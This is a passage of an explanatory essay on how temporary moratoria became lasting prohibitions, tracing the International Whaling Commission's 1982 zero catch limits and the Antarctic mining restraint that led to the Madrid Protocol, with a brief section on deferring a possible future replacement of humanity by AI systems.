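# Temporary Technology Moratoria That Became Lasting Prohibitions

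## What is a moratorium, and when has it become a lasting prohibition?

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, set commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* applied the limits from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter" and called for a reassessment "by 1990 at the latest", but the limits are still zero today. Officials have used several names for the decision. The commission's later explanatory page, *The 'moratorium'*, calls it a pause or "moratorium", and the American fisheries agency's guide, NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, calls it "a temporary ban". The British environment ministry's press release, Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* (2026), calls it a "global ban".

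Governments, treaty bodies and scientists have often halted an activity temporarily, intending to decide later whether to allow it. Many of these halts ended, but a few, including those on commercial whaling and Antarctic mining, led to restraints that are still in force decades later. This history is relevant to a proposal to postpone the much larger decision of whether AI systems should one day replace humanity.

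### Moratoria and prohibitions

A moratorium suspends an activity, and those who adopt it initially present it as temporary. The word goes back to Roman law, where an imperial edict could let debtors delay payment. Merriam-Webster's entry for *moratorium* still lists that sense, along with the broader "a waiting period set by an authority" and "a suspension of activity".

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve historical cases and places a moratorium between consent and prohibition. When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume, resume under controls, or stay forbidden. Herzog and Parson treat the provisional element as essential, even where nobody wrote down when the halt should end. In their view, specifying a moratorium requires settling its scope (which activity stops), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds, who may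 be different people) and its termination conditions.

A moratorium is temporary, while a prohibition is better understood as a rule against an activity with no stated end. SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, describes bans as permanent, but legislatures can repeal statutes, and states can amend treaties or leave them. The difference is therefore whether the adopters announced the rule as temporary, not how hard it is to remove. A moratorium that only a large majority can lift may last longer than a statute that a bare majority can repeal.

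In practice, people mix up "moratorium" and "ban". Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale modification of the climate, and found that one campaigning organisation, the ETC Group, used the two words interchangeably.

### What happens if nobody acts

Herzog and Parson sort the conditions for ending a moratorium by duration, outside events and decision procedure. The type of condition matters because it affects what happens if no one acts.

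A fixed-term moratorium with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so anyone who wants it to continue has to win a majority vote, obtain a signature or reach a consensus before then. The American and Mexican governments chose a fixed term in 2000, when they barred drilling for ten years in a strip extending 1.4 nautical miles on either side of a new seabed boundary in the Gulf of Mexico.

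A conditional moratorium is meant to last until a stated condition is met, such as proof of safety or the conclusion of a treaty. Inaction usually prolongs it, because someone has to do the research or negotiate the agreement, and someone then has to judge whether the result is good enough. How much this favours the restraint depends on the condition. One of Herzog and Parson's examples is a moratorium that ends if global warming exceeds 2.5 degrees Celsius, which leaves little to dispute because temperature can be measured. Conditions about the quality of governance are harder to judge. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment*, an essay against a formal halt to solar geoengineering, discusses a 2010 invitation from the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity for governments to hold off in the absence of "transparent and effective control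 and regulatory mechanisms". People who all want good governance may still disagree about what it requires, and unless negotiators set a time limit, the halt could last far longer than any of them expected.

The remaining form is open-ended, with a review clause that obliges or permits the adopters to reconsider the rule. The rule stays in force if they decide nothing, whether because they never meet or because they meet and fail to agree. The 1982 whaling decision has this form. It sets a date for the assessment but none for the end of the zero catch limits.

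Sunset clauses and review clauses can look alike because both set a date. When that date comes, a restraint with a sunset clause ends unless the people who want to keep it have the votes to extend it, while one with a review clause continues unless the people who want it lifted have the votes to end it.

Negotiators tend to choose a moratorium's form according to what they want from it. Some supporters of a halt hope to stop the activity for good, others want time for rules to catch up, and others only want to reassure the public so that research can proceed. Just Security expects the first group to press for terms that are as hard as possible to unwind and the last group to ask for something light, such as a short fixed period. The terms are not always binding. Herzog and Parson point out that termination conditions may work as guidelines or shared expectations, depending on whether the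 moratorium is voluntary and who decides whether to end it.

### Hardening

A temporary restriction hardens when it outlasts its stated term or condition, or when a prohibition replaces it. This can happen in three ways.

A moratorium hardens by inaction when its review date passes and nothing changes. For example, the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (2005) lists "no modifications" for the zero catch limits, fifteen years after the assessment was due.

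In hardening by renewal, officials extend the term repeatedly, or extend it once until an event that never happens. The United States Congress halted nuclear weapons tests in 1992 until at least July 1993, and President Clinton then extended the halt until a comprehensive test ban treaty entered into force. This replaced a one-year term with a condition that a single government could leave unmet, because all forty-four states with nuclear technology must ratify the treaty. When Herzog and Parson wrote, eight of the forty-four, including the United States, had not ratified it, and American testing had not resumed.

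A moratorium hardens by replacement when a permanent rule takes its place. In the 1970s the states that govern Antarctica agreed to a voluntary halt to mineral exploration while they negotiated a mining treaty. In 1991, after that treaty had failed, they adopted the Madrid Protocol, a ban with no end date. Herzog and Parson loosely call this ban a "fifty-year moratorium". After fifty years the parties may hold a review conference, but the ban continues if they never do.

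### A test for hardening

To tell whether an old moratorium has become a lasting prohibition, a reader can ask when or under what conditions its adopters said it would end, what happened when that point came, and who would have to act to lift it now.

It is safer to judge a moratorium's stated end by its text than by its adopters' intentions, because adopters often disagree about what they are adopting. The Whaling Commission's account of its 1982 decision mentions both scientific uncertainty about safe catches and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling", so some governments in the majority may have voted for a pause and others to end commercial whaling. *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment*, which takes one side of the dispute, uses the wording and surrounding documents to argue that the measure was a temporary response to uncertain science, and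 blames campaigners for recasting it as a permanent prohibition. Just Security describes the same measure as having evolved into a de facto ban. The two accounts are compatible, because the first concerns what the commission agreed in 1982 and the second concerns what came of it. Where both kinds of account are right, a temporary measure has become a lasting prohibition.

A conditional moratorium becomes a lasting prohibition when its condition is met and the halt stays in place, or when its adopters add to the condition as it comes within reach. It does not become one simply because its condition is still unmet, even after thirty years. The Whaling Commission did something close to adding to the condition. Its scientists spent more than eight years on a method for setting safe catches, and the members accepted the method but also agreed that an inspection scheme had to be in place before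 whaling could resume.

A provisional restraint works much like a prohibition when the people who want the activity back must secure a decision to lift it. If it continues only because governments choose to extend it, it has merely run late. The Gulf of Mexico drilling ban outlasted its ten years because the two governments extended it to 2014. By the letter of the definition, this made it slightly more like a lasting prohibition, but the extension took a fresh decision, and the governments were using the time to work out how to share the oil. They signed a fuller agreement in 2012 and ended the moratorium when it took effect, and by 2014 the United States was issuing leases in the area. By contrast, the whaling limits stay at zero unless three quarters of the votes go to changing them.

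### What is easily mistaken for hardening

Some bans never had an end date, so their survival is not evidence of what happens to temporary measures. One example is the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had suspended testing when talks began in 1958, but they dropped the suspension in 1961, so the treaty did not replace a moratorium that was still in force. Many national laws against human cloning were also open-ended when legislatures passed them, and they should be counted as durable prohibitions rather than as moratoria that became permanent.

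A moratorium may also remain formally in force while the activity continues. Whaling is a partial example. Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales commercially, according to *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger*, an October 2026 report in the German newspaper taz. Greenpeace says in the same report that the moratorium covers only large whales, and that hunters kill more than 100,000 dolphins and small whales a year. Judging the moratorium's success by its forty years in force would therefore overstate how much hunting it has stopped.

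A de facto moratorium is a halt without a formal rule, such as when officials issue no permits. The European Union's halt on authorising genetically modified crops, one of Herzog and Parson's twelve cases, was an example. The test is hard to apply to these halts because, without a written rule, there may be no stated end to compare with the outcome.

Finally, many moratoria exist only as calls that no authority adopted. Herzog and Parson leave these out of their cases, among them the campaign for a worldwide moratorium on the death penalty and the 2015 proposals to hold off using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on the human germ line, the cells that pass genes to descendants. The 2010 biodiversity decision on climate engineering is harder to place, because an official body did adopt it. But the decision, as Just Security complains, was a non-binding invitation to governments to consider some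 guidance, with an exception for certain small-scale research. People now often describe it as a moratorium on climate intervention in general. Herzog and Parson list it among their eighteen proposals, which seems right, because a call that nobody obeyed cannot become a lasting prohibition.

### Deferring AI succession

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the beings who hold most power or make up most of the future population. Some people would welcome it under the right conditions, while others would never accept it. Deferring AI succession would mean deciding collectively not to allow it for now and to leave the question for later. This would take the form of a moratorium, which so far has only been proposed.

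A closely related idea is the long reflection, a proposed long and stable period in which humanity would work out what is of value before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. The economist Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths ranging from the philosopher Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" to William MacAskill's perhaps a million years. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach such a period without first making the choices it is meant for, such as setting up a world government or re-engineering human minds. He also wonders why people who had reflected together for ten thousand years would want to stop.

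Stocker's worry about stopping applies to any deferral, because people usually defend deferral as the choice that keeps both options open. They argue that succession may be impossible to undo, whereas a society that waits can still go ahead later, so even someone who suspects that succession would be good has reason to wait. But this works only if later generations can lift the restraint. If it becomes permanent through inaction, they will have ruled out succession without ever deciding to. If it lapses after five years, it will have protected very little. Just Security observes that the word "moratorium", though it comes from a neutral word for delay, tends to mark the suspended activity as undesirable, which could discourage people from studying it. If succession were deferred, the research most at risk would be the work meant to inform the later decision.

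## How did a whaling pause due for review by 1990 last forty years?

Governments argued about the zero catch limits for decades, so it is a little unfair to say that the whaling moratorium lasted through inaction. Their scientists designed a method for setting safe catches, their officials drafted inspection schemes, and they voted several times on proposals to end the moratorium, all of which failed.

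### From Stockholm to the 1982 vote

Whaling fleets killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, according to the *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service for environmental diplomacy. Whaling countries dominated the International Whaling Commission (IWC) at the time, and Hurd writes in *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) that they set quotas so high that fleets sometimes could not fill them.

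In 1972 the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm recommended a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission rejected the idea as having "no scientific basis", according to *The Dawn of the New Whaling* by Moronuki, who directs fisheries negotiations for Japan's Fisheries Agency. Similar proposals failed there over the following decade. The voting rule helped the whalers at this stage. Catch limits are set in the Schedule, a binding list of rules attached to the 1946 whaling convention, and amending the Schedule requires three-quarters of the votes cast.

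According to Hurd, governments opposed to whaling then joined the commission to move its median voter, many with the backing of new campaign groups. The United States also used threats to bring in whaling countries. Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, recounts that in 1978 the American commerce secretary threatened Chile, South Korea and Peru with a formal finding that could lead to a ban on their fish exports unless they joined, and all three did.

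The moratorium passed in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against it. It needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

The decision became paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, which sets the catch limits at zero and requires the commission to keep them under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990, the commission was to assess how the decision had affected whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits".

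Moronuki reads those last words as an instruction to set limits above zero by 1990, which he thinks the commission ignored. But "consider" covers both the modification and the new limits, so the members had to think about other limits and were free to reject them. He has a stronger case about the purpose. The International Whaling Commission accepts that the wording implied that limits above zero might become possible for certain stocks once the science improved. Anyone who voted for the text in 1982 had reason to expect a real reconsideration, and whaling governments had reason to expect that better science would count in their favour.

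### A safe method, then more conditions

One obstacle to setting quotas in 1982 was that the procedure required data on whale stocks that biologists did not have, so they could not agree on limits. The commission's Scientific Committee, a body of whale biologists, began its comprehensive assessment by reviewing the size, recent trend and productivity of the stocks. Its members expected their data to stay poor, so they also set out to design a procedure that would be safe even with poor data.

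This took them more than eight years. The result, the Revised Management Procedure, calculates a catch limit for each stock (the whales of one species in a particular area) from recorded catches and estimates of current numbers. It allows catches only from plentiful stocks. Moronuki calls it very conservative and says that a century of hunting within its limits would not harm a stock.

The science was part of the political contest. Caron reports that Japan and Iceland proposed a management formula first, and that the committee then decided to also consider a rival formula from non-whaling countries. Kazumi Sakuramoto, who had helped develop the Japanese version, found this ironic. He thought scientists on the other side could no longer win by repeating that nobody could manage whaling safely, so they had produced their own formula for managing it.

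The committee had its procedure by 1992, but the commission would not adopt it. The committee's chair, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. He said it was unacceptable for a body with a mandate to manage whaling "not to have a workable procedure on its books". The commission endorsed the procedure in 1994.

Several governments now wanted to lift the moratorium for certain stocks of minke whales, a small and relatively numerous species. But the commission had made an inspection scheme a condition for lifting it, and that scheme did not yet exist. Members called the catch formula and the rules for enforcing it the Revised Management Scheme. The commission's own history of the talks shows that this package grew as they negotiated.

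| Year | Matters under negotiation |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Inspectors and observers; keeping total catches within the limits; writing the formula into the Schedule |
| 2001 | How many observers; tracking of vessels; how often crews report; a DNA register of every whale killed; tracing products on sale; who pays |
| 2003 | Rival systems for verifying catches; dividing the costs among governments; ways to deal with breaches |
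| 2004 | A first phase of coastal whaling only; a committee to review breaches; a code of conduct for scientific whaling; the suffering of hunted whales |

Moronuki accuses anti-whaling governments of adding new conditions whenever negotiators came close to agreement. By his account, negotiators settled the monitoring system fairly early, but those governments then demanded faster deaths for whales, DNA checks in Japan's domestic markets, and that whaling countries pay for all the international surveillance.

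The table partly supports him, but several of the later items follow from the first. Somebody has to pay for observers, and a DNA register can show whether meat in a market came from a legal catch. A code for scientific whaling can be defended on similar grounds, because catches under scientific permits fall outside the commercial limits. Animal welfare is the clearest addition, because it may be a good reason to restrict whaling but has nothing to do with whether a stock can sustain a given catch.

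In 2004 the commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a compromise under which paragraph 10(e) would lapse on a set date. For an initial period of perhaps five years, commercial whaling would be legal only in national waters, and catch limits above zero would be possible only for the few stocks on which the scientists had given advice under their procedure. Some governments thought this a good basis for further work. Others found the verification, welfare and compliance measures too weak, and some objected to any link between completing the scheme and lifting the moratorium. The last objection mattered most, because whaling countries had little reason to make further concessions if completing the scheme would not end the moratorium.

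In 2005 Japan forced a vote on its own version of the scheme, which would have lifted the moratorium. It failed, with 23 votes in favour, 29 against and 5 abstentions. The members then voted on two plans for continuing the talks. One from Denmark and South Korea received 2 votes, and one from Germany, Ireland and South Africa passed with 25 votes in favour and 28 abstentions. A working group met in Cambridge early in 2006 and decided to postpone collective work. At the annual meeting that summer, the group declared the talks at an impasse, and the commission scheduled nothing further for the coming year. Moronuki dates the formal decision to suspend the talks indefinitely to 2011.

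### From uncertain stocks to opposition in principle

The 2006 meeting, in St Kitts and Nevis, was also the only time the whaling side won a majority. Japan and several allies proposed a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", and it passed by 33 votes to 32, according to *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a press release from anti-whaling campaigners published by Scoop. A declaration needs only a simple majority and cannot change the Schedule, so the zero catch limits stayed.

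Between 2007 and 2010, negotiators made one more serious attempt at a bargain. Whaling countries would give up their exemptions and accept quotas below their actual catches and a new sanctuary in the South Atlantic. In return, anti-whaling countries would agree to end the moratorium. Hurd estimates that whalers killed about 2,000 whales in 2008 and that the deal might have cut this to fewer than 1,000.

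Activists on both sides attacked the plan when it became public, and it collapsed at the 2010 meeting in Agadir, Morocco. The chief American delegate said nearly three years of talks had ended in an impasse, the Taipei Times (2010) reported, and anti-whaling groups celebrated because the ban remained. Hurd concludes that the opponents of whaling had stopped bargaining over numbers, saw a choice between legal and illegal commercial whaling, and preferred an illegal hunt of 2,000 whales to a legal hunt of half that size. He compares the conflict to a dispute over territory that neither party will divide.

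That explanation probably overstates the role of campaigners. Japan had agreed to reduce its Antarctic quota from 935 whales in 2010 to 200 in 2020 but, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, would not accept a set date for ending the hunt. Opponents could also reasonably doubt that a legal quota would stay low once the ban was lifted.

In 2014 Japan tested its opponents' reasons by requesting a quota of 17 minke whales for its coastal communities. It had calculated the quota with the commission's own formula, and it offered domestic inspection and DNA tracing. The proposal failed. Moronuki says that one government objected that the calculation was incomplete, but when Japan asked whether it would support a completed one, it replied that it opposed whaling in any case. He reports that Japan asked its opponents again in writing and got the same answers, that they were against whaling,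 that the moratorium must stay, and that whales deserve protection. Moronuki is a party to the dispute and his summary of his opponents is hardly generous, but their public statements since then are consistent with it.

In September 2018, at a meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, the International Whaling Commission adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by 40 votes to 27, with 4 abstentions. The declaration reaffirmed the importance of maintaining the moratorium, called lethal research unnecessary, and gave the commission responsibility for restoring whale populations to their levels before industrial whaling. This changed the reference point, because a stock can be large enough to hunt sustainably and still be far below its size in, say, 1800.

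The next day the members voted on Japan's "Way Forward" package. It would have created a Sustainable Whaling Committee and allowed catch limits for stocks that the scientists judged healthy. It would also have let a simple majority adopt measures that the relevant committee had already approved by consensus. The package lost by 27 votes to 41, with 2 abstentions. Norway called the commission dysfunctional for ignoring the convention's purpose, and Liberia complained that members were blindly adhering to a halt that was supposed to be temporary. New Zealand's delegate replied that the commission had set catch limits and that they were zero.

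Some opponents still gave scientific reasons. The European Union's members pointed to unresolved discrepancies in counts of Antarctic minke whales, and Costa Rica said many species had barely recovered. Scientific uncertainty thus remained an argument alongside principle, but after 1994 it was no longer enough to justify zero limits on every stock.

Japan gave notice in December 2018 and left the convention on 30 June 2019. Its whalers sailed the next day.

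### Why neither side can change the rule

The three-quarters rule only partly explains the moratorium's survival. It decided the outcome in 2006, when a bare majority favoured the whalers. But the proposals to resume whaling in 2005 and 2018 won less than half the votes, so a simple-majority rule would also have kept the zero catch limits in place.

The text's default mattered more. Caron observes that the moratorium's terms called for a reassessment but required no new approval for it to continue. If paragraph 10(e) had contained a sunset clause, opponents of whaling would have needed three-quarters of the votes to renew the moratorium. They were one vote short of half in 2006, and the Florianópolis Declaration, a straightforward test of support for the moratorium, won 60 percent. Governments might have voted differently with the moratorium really at stake, but on these figures it would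 probably have lapsed by 2006 at the latest.

The three-quarters majority rule has also blocked proposals from opponents of whaling. Latin American governments have proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since 1998. The proposal won a majority of 39 to 25 in 2018, which was not enough. In 2024 the vote was 40 to 14, with 3 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), and one changed vote would have carried it. In Hobart, Australia, in 2026, it fell four votes short, as taz reported, and Greenpeace noted that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had not sent delegates. Norway argued in 2024 that a sanctuary would be redundant in waters that the moratorium already covers. Japan tried and failed in 2005 and 2006 to abolish the existing sanctuary in the Southern Ocean.

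So whatever the commission adopted while one side had a large majority has stayed. Several members have since switched sides, in both directions. Antigua and Barbuda and St Lucia voted for the moratorium in 1982 and sponsored a resolution aimed at lifting it in 2024. Brazil and Peru voted against it in 1982, and both sponsored the Florianópolis Declaration. Hurd says that both blocs hold together partly through political pressure and side payments, so a country may change its vote without changing its view. Even so, the group of governments that keeps the moratorium in force today differs somewhat from the group that adopted it.

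### The whaling that continued

A ban that really stopped Norway, Iceland and Japan from whaling might have met stronger resistance. This one left three legal ways around it.

A government that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in 1982. In the Antarctic season of 1985/86, the first the zero limits covered, Japan killed 1,941 minke whales and the Soviet Union 3,028, according to the International Whaling Commission's table of catches. Norway ran a small scientific hunt at first, then resumed commercial whaling under its objection in 1993.

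Iceland, which had not objected in 1982, used a reservation, a similar exemption that a country claims when it joins a treaty. It left the commission in 1992, returned in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan, by contrast, withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista, a data company. American law required the government to cut a country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half if that country undermined the commission's work. Japan then used the article of the convention that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research, and took 17,637 whales under such permits between 1987 and 2019. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the scientific aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify the numbers killed, and ordered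 a halt. Japan announced a new Antarctic programme the following year.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, puts the total for the three countries at more than 44,000 whales from 1986 to August 2024. Fleets killed more than that in 1961 alone, when the official figure was about 66,000, according to Hurd. He gives an official figure of 386 for 1989, after which the number rose again. The commission's table shows no blue whales caught since the moratorium.

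The exemptions probably helped the moratorium last. Hurd describes the whaling countries as fairly content with an arrangement that let them hunt while the formal ban stood, and this gave them less reason to break up the commission. Japan's departure fits this explanation. It tolerated the moratorium for three decades while it could issue its own permits, and it left a few years after the court cast doubt on them, although Moronuki gives the 2018 votes as the reason.

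### Hobart and Iceland in 2026

The title of Antigua and Barbuda's 2024 resolution openly described a programme for whale stocks "aimed towards lifting the moratorium". Its sponsors withdrew it after it failed to find consensus. They revised it for the commission's meeting in Hobart, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, and the new title referred instead to the "sustainable use" of whales, according to the agenda in Earthmind's *70th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC70)*. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the text still contained a path back to commercial whaling, and that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day.

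The opposing side had strengthened its position in 2024 with a resolution criticising the recent expansion of commercial whaling. It passed by 37 votes to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Norway was the only whaling country to vote against it, and Iceland abstained. The margin exaggerates the shift in opinion since 2018, because Japan no longer had a vote and delegates from several developing countries had trouble getting visas for the meeting in Peru.

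Iceland may now end its hunt by domestic law. It suspended the 2023 hunt after a government report on harpooned whales that took two hours to die, according to LB.ua's *Ісландія внесе законопроєкт про заборону полювання на китів у її водах* (2026). An interim government gave the country's last whaling company, Hvalur, a five-year licence in 2024. Hvalur was hunting again in the summer of 2026, and by 9 September it had killed 80 fin whales out of a quota of 150. That day the government, which has a majority in parliament, announced a bill for February 2027 that would ban whaling permanently, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

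If the bill passes, Iceland, which was exempt from the international moratorium, will have its own ban. Hurd suggested in 2012 that the campaign's future might lie in the domestic politics of whaling countries, and Iceland is the best evidence so far. The trigger there was the suffering of individual animals, which paragraph 10(e) does not mention and which a new survey showing plentiful fin whales would not address.

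### Success, failure, or both

Observers disagree about what the moratorium achieved, partly because they disagree about what to measure. Hurd judged the regulation of whaling a tremendous success for whales because it brought almost every species out of danger of extinction. He also thought the commission was so paralysed that it might not survive. Its members could not agree to enforce the ban or to change it, and the countries that most needed regulating were hunting outside its control. Fourteen years later the commission still has 89 member governments, so it has proved more durable than he feared. Parsons (2026), in *The evolution of the International Whaling Commission*, finds that its members now give subjects such as pollution, whale-watching and protected areas at least as much priority as the old fight over quotas.

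*Arrested Development* (2008), by the political scientist Jennifer Bailey, treats the campaign against whaling as a case of failed norm change. She argues that many governments came to see commercial whaling as wrong, but whaling countries did not accept this as a norm. Hurd, by contrast, describes a powerful norm that has made a catch limit of zero the starting point for every negotiation.

The voting record supports each of them on a different point. Forty years of argument have not persuaded Norway or Japan, and in 2018 more than a third of the governments that took a side voted against reaffirming the moratorium. But whaling governments have gone to great trouble to describe their hunts as research or justify them by legal exemptions, which suggests that they feel some pressure from the rule. The moratorium could last without a universal norm because opponents of whaling have always had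 enough votes to defeat proposals to lift it.

Whaling countries and some lawyers argue that the commission, set up to make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry", in the convention's words, has used a temporary measure to abandon its purpose. Their complaint is persuasive about how the members treated the 1982 bargain, since the scientists delivered a method for setting catch limits and the commission still set none above zero. The argument that the commission broke the law is weaker, because paragraph 10(e) requires the members to consider new limits but leaves the decision to their votes.

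### How much did falling demand do?

Perhaps the moratorium lasted because hardly anyone wanted whale meat. At the 2018 meeting Mexico called consumption small and declining, and in 2024 governments opposed to lifting the ban cited low global demand. Hurd found that government subsidies sustained whaling in every country that still practised it. Even in 1993, a spokesman for Japan's fishing industry conceded that most Japanese people did not eat whale meat, though he said whaling was central to the culture of some coastal towns.

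Countries not bound by the ban provide the best test of whether it was holding back a large market. Norway has been exempt from the start, and Japan has been free of the zero limits since July 2019. Yet when Japan resumed commercial whaling, it sent out only five small vessels and a factory ship with two catcher boats, and it gave up Antarctic whaling at the same time. A large market would probably have drawn a much bigger fleet. Moronuki's own complaint that the quota of 17 whales Japan requested in 2014 would not have been profitable also suggests that the market was small.

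Demand cannot explain the timing, however. Japanese and Soviet fleets killed almost 5,000 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1985/86, but by 1989 the catch from all whaling was 386, according to Hurd. Demand does not fall that quickly, and the zero limits and the American threats caused most of the decline in those years.

Demand also depends partly on the ban. In the early 1980s Norway killed roughly 2,000 minke whales a year and sold most of the products to Japan, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. A separate treaty on wildlife trade has since restricted such sales to countries that hold exemptions from it or never joined. Less trade and a worse reputation would shrink the market even if tastes had stayed the same.

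Weak demand therefore explains why so few governments fought hard to end the moratorium better than it explains why the moratorium stayed in force. The market was small enough that Japan could make do with research permits for three decades and most other former whaling countries could stop altogether. If the industry had been large and growing, more governments would have had a reason to object in 1982 or to leave the International Whaling Commission afterwards, and the zero limits might have ended up binding only countries that did not want to hunt.

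## How did an interim restraint on Antarctic mining become a ban with no end date?

The whaling moratorium has lasted because its opponents never had the votes to end it. In Antarctica, by contrast, the governments that had agreed to hold off on mining until they had rules for it finished writing the rules, then abandoned them and banned mining instead.

### A pause to write mining rules

The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty left out minerals because they thought it was too early to deal with them. The subject came up again in 1970, when geophysical companies asked about prospecting in the ocean around the continent, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a collection of official documents. The decision belonged to the Consultative Parties, the treaty's voting members, which decide by consensus.

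At their 1975 meeting in Oslo, these governments urged "states and persons" to refrain from commercial exploration and exploitation while they looked for "timely agreed solutions", according to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Eighth Consultative Meeting* (1976). They also said they would keep the matter under review in light of what others might do, so the restraint might not have lasted if another country had started drilling. Norway's foreign minister, Knut Frydenlund, told the delegates that the world's shrinking resources would inevitably put pressure on unused ones.

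A fuller version, Recommendation IX-1, followed two years later in London (printed in Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake Antarctica*, 1978). Under it, governments would urge their nationals and other states to refrain from all mineral exploration and exploitation "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime". This was a conditional moratorium, and a weak one, since governments promised only to urge restraint.

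The restraint was to last until governments agreed on rules for mining. Lord Goronwy-Roberts, a British minister, told Parliament that the meeting had recommended rapid action towards an agreed approach to exploration and exploitation, according to Hansard (1977), the parliamentary record. A New Zealand newspaper, The Press, in *Antarctic agreement* (1977), reported an "embargo" while scientists assessed the environmental effects. Recommendation IX-1 does describe the scientific data as inadequate, but governments could have ended the restraint without first proving that mining was safe.

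### The convention that would have allowed mining

The rules took eleven years. The main difficulty was the dispute over territory. Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, most other governments recognise none of the claims, and the 1959 treaty sets the dispute aside. A mining licence would reopen it, because governments would have to decide who issues the licence and who collects the revenue. The Consultative Parties agreed to negotiate once they had found a formula on sovereignty in 1981. They held twelve sessions between June 1982 and June 1988, while the number of parties grew from 14 to 20.

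The result was the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, known as CRAMRA. It divided mining into three stages. A company could prospect without permission from any treaty body if its government gave nine months' notice. Prospecting included surveys and drilling down to 25 metres. Before a company could explore, a government had to ask a new commission to open the area, and the commission could do that only by consensus. A regulatory committee would then set conditions and issue permits, first for exploration and later for production.

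Nothing could go ahead until the responsible body had judged that it would not cause significant harm to air, water, wildlife or climate, and that the means existed to respond to accidents. Production would also have to wait for a further agreement on liability for damage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The Antarctic as a Park*. Article 3 of the convention banned mining outside this system.

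When the governments adopted the convention on 2 June 1988, the condition of 1977 had arguably been met, because an agreed regime now existed. But the convention was not yet in force, and companies might have rushed in before it was. The governments therefore agreed to keep urging restraint until the convention entered into force, and they extended the restraint to cover prospecting. This was a sensible way to fill the gap, but the restraint now depended on an event that never happened, as the American halt on nuclear testing later did.

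### Why it failed after everyone had agreed

All 20 Consultative Parties, including Australia and France, had adopted the convention by consensus. To enter into force, it needed 16 ratifications, including one from every state with a territorial claim. Australia and France both have claims, so either could stop the convention by not ratifying it.

On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his government opposed mining in Antarctica and would not sign the minerals convention. In August the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in calling mining incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment, according to the government's Australian Antarctic Program. Anderson wrote in *Antarctic Treaty Talks Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining* that the convention had seemed certain to pass six months earlier, but that many observers now thought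 it as good as dead. He attributed the reversal to pressure from environmentalists, who feared that any system for permitting mining, however strict, would lead to mining.

Under the convention, Australia could have vetoed every request to open an area to mining. But companies could prospect without asking permission and keep commercially valuable data to themselves, and a government that wanted the continent closed would have had to refuse each request as it came. A ban would keep the continent closed without any further action by that government, so the environmentalists were probably right that it would be easier to maintain for fifty years.

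The minerals were also worth little. In 1979 a group of experts convened by the treaty governments saw little likelihood of commercial exploitation in the foreseeable future, except perhaps of offshore oil and gas. Hawke therefore gave up only a remote prospect, and no mining company held an Antarctic licence. The poor prospects help to explain why a prime minister could so easily abandon six years of diplomacy once the convention had become a political issue at home. They cannot explain the timing, because they were just as poor when the talks opened in 1982.

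Britain and the United States at first opposed the Australian and French proposal for a wilderness park. At talks in Paris in October 1989, they refused to discuss it and insisted on implementing the convention, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Britain Rebuff Bid to Reserve Antarctica for Wildlife*. The meeting did agree to hold a special session on environmental protection. That session opened in Chile in November 1990, and in less than a year the governments wrote the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol.

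### The American objection

By June 1991, 25 of the 26 Consultative Parties were ready to sign. The exception was the United States, whose chief delegate, Curtis Bohlen, said it needed more time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. The dispute was about how governments could later change the ban. The draft that negotiators had settled in April would have required every Consultative Party to agree to any change, even after fifty years.

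American politicians disagreed about how long the ban should last. Congress passed a law in 1990 favouring an indefinite prohibition. In a floor speech published by Vote Smart, a senator accused President George H. W. Bush of sending his negotiators to Madrid to seek a temporary ban of "maybe 20 or 30 years". If this partisan account is accurate, a ban on the terms the Bush administration first wanted would have expired by 2028 at the latest.

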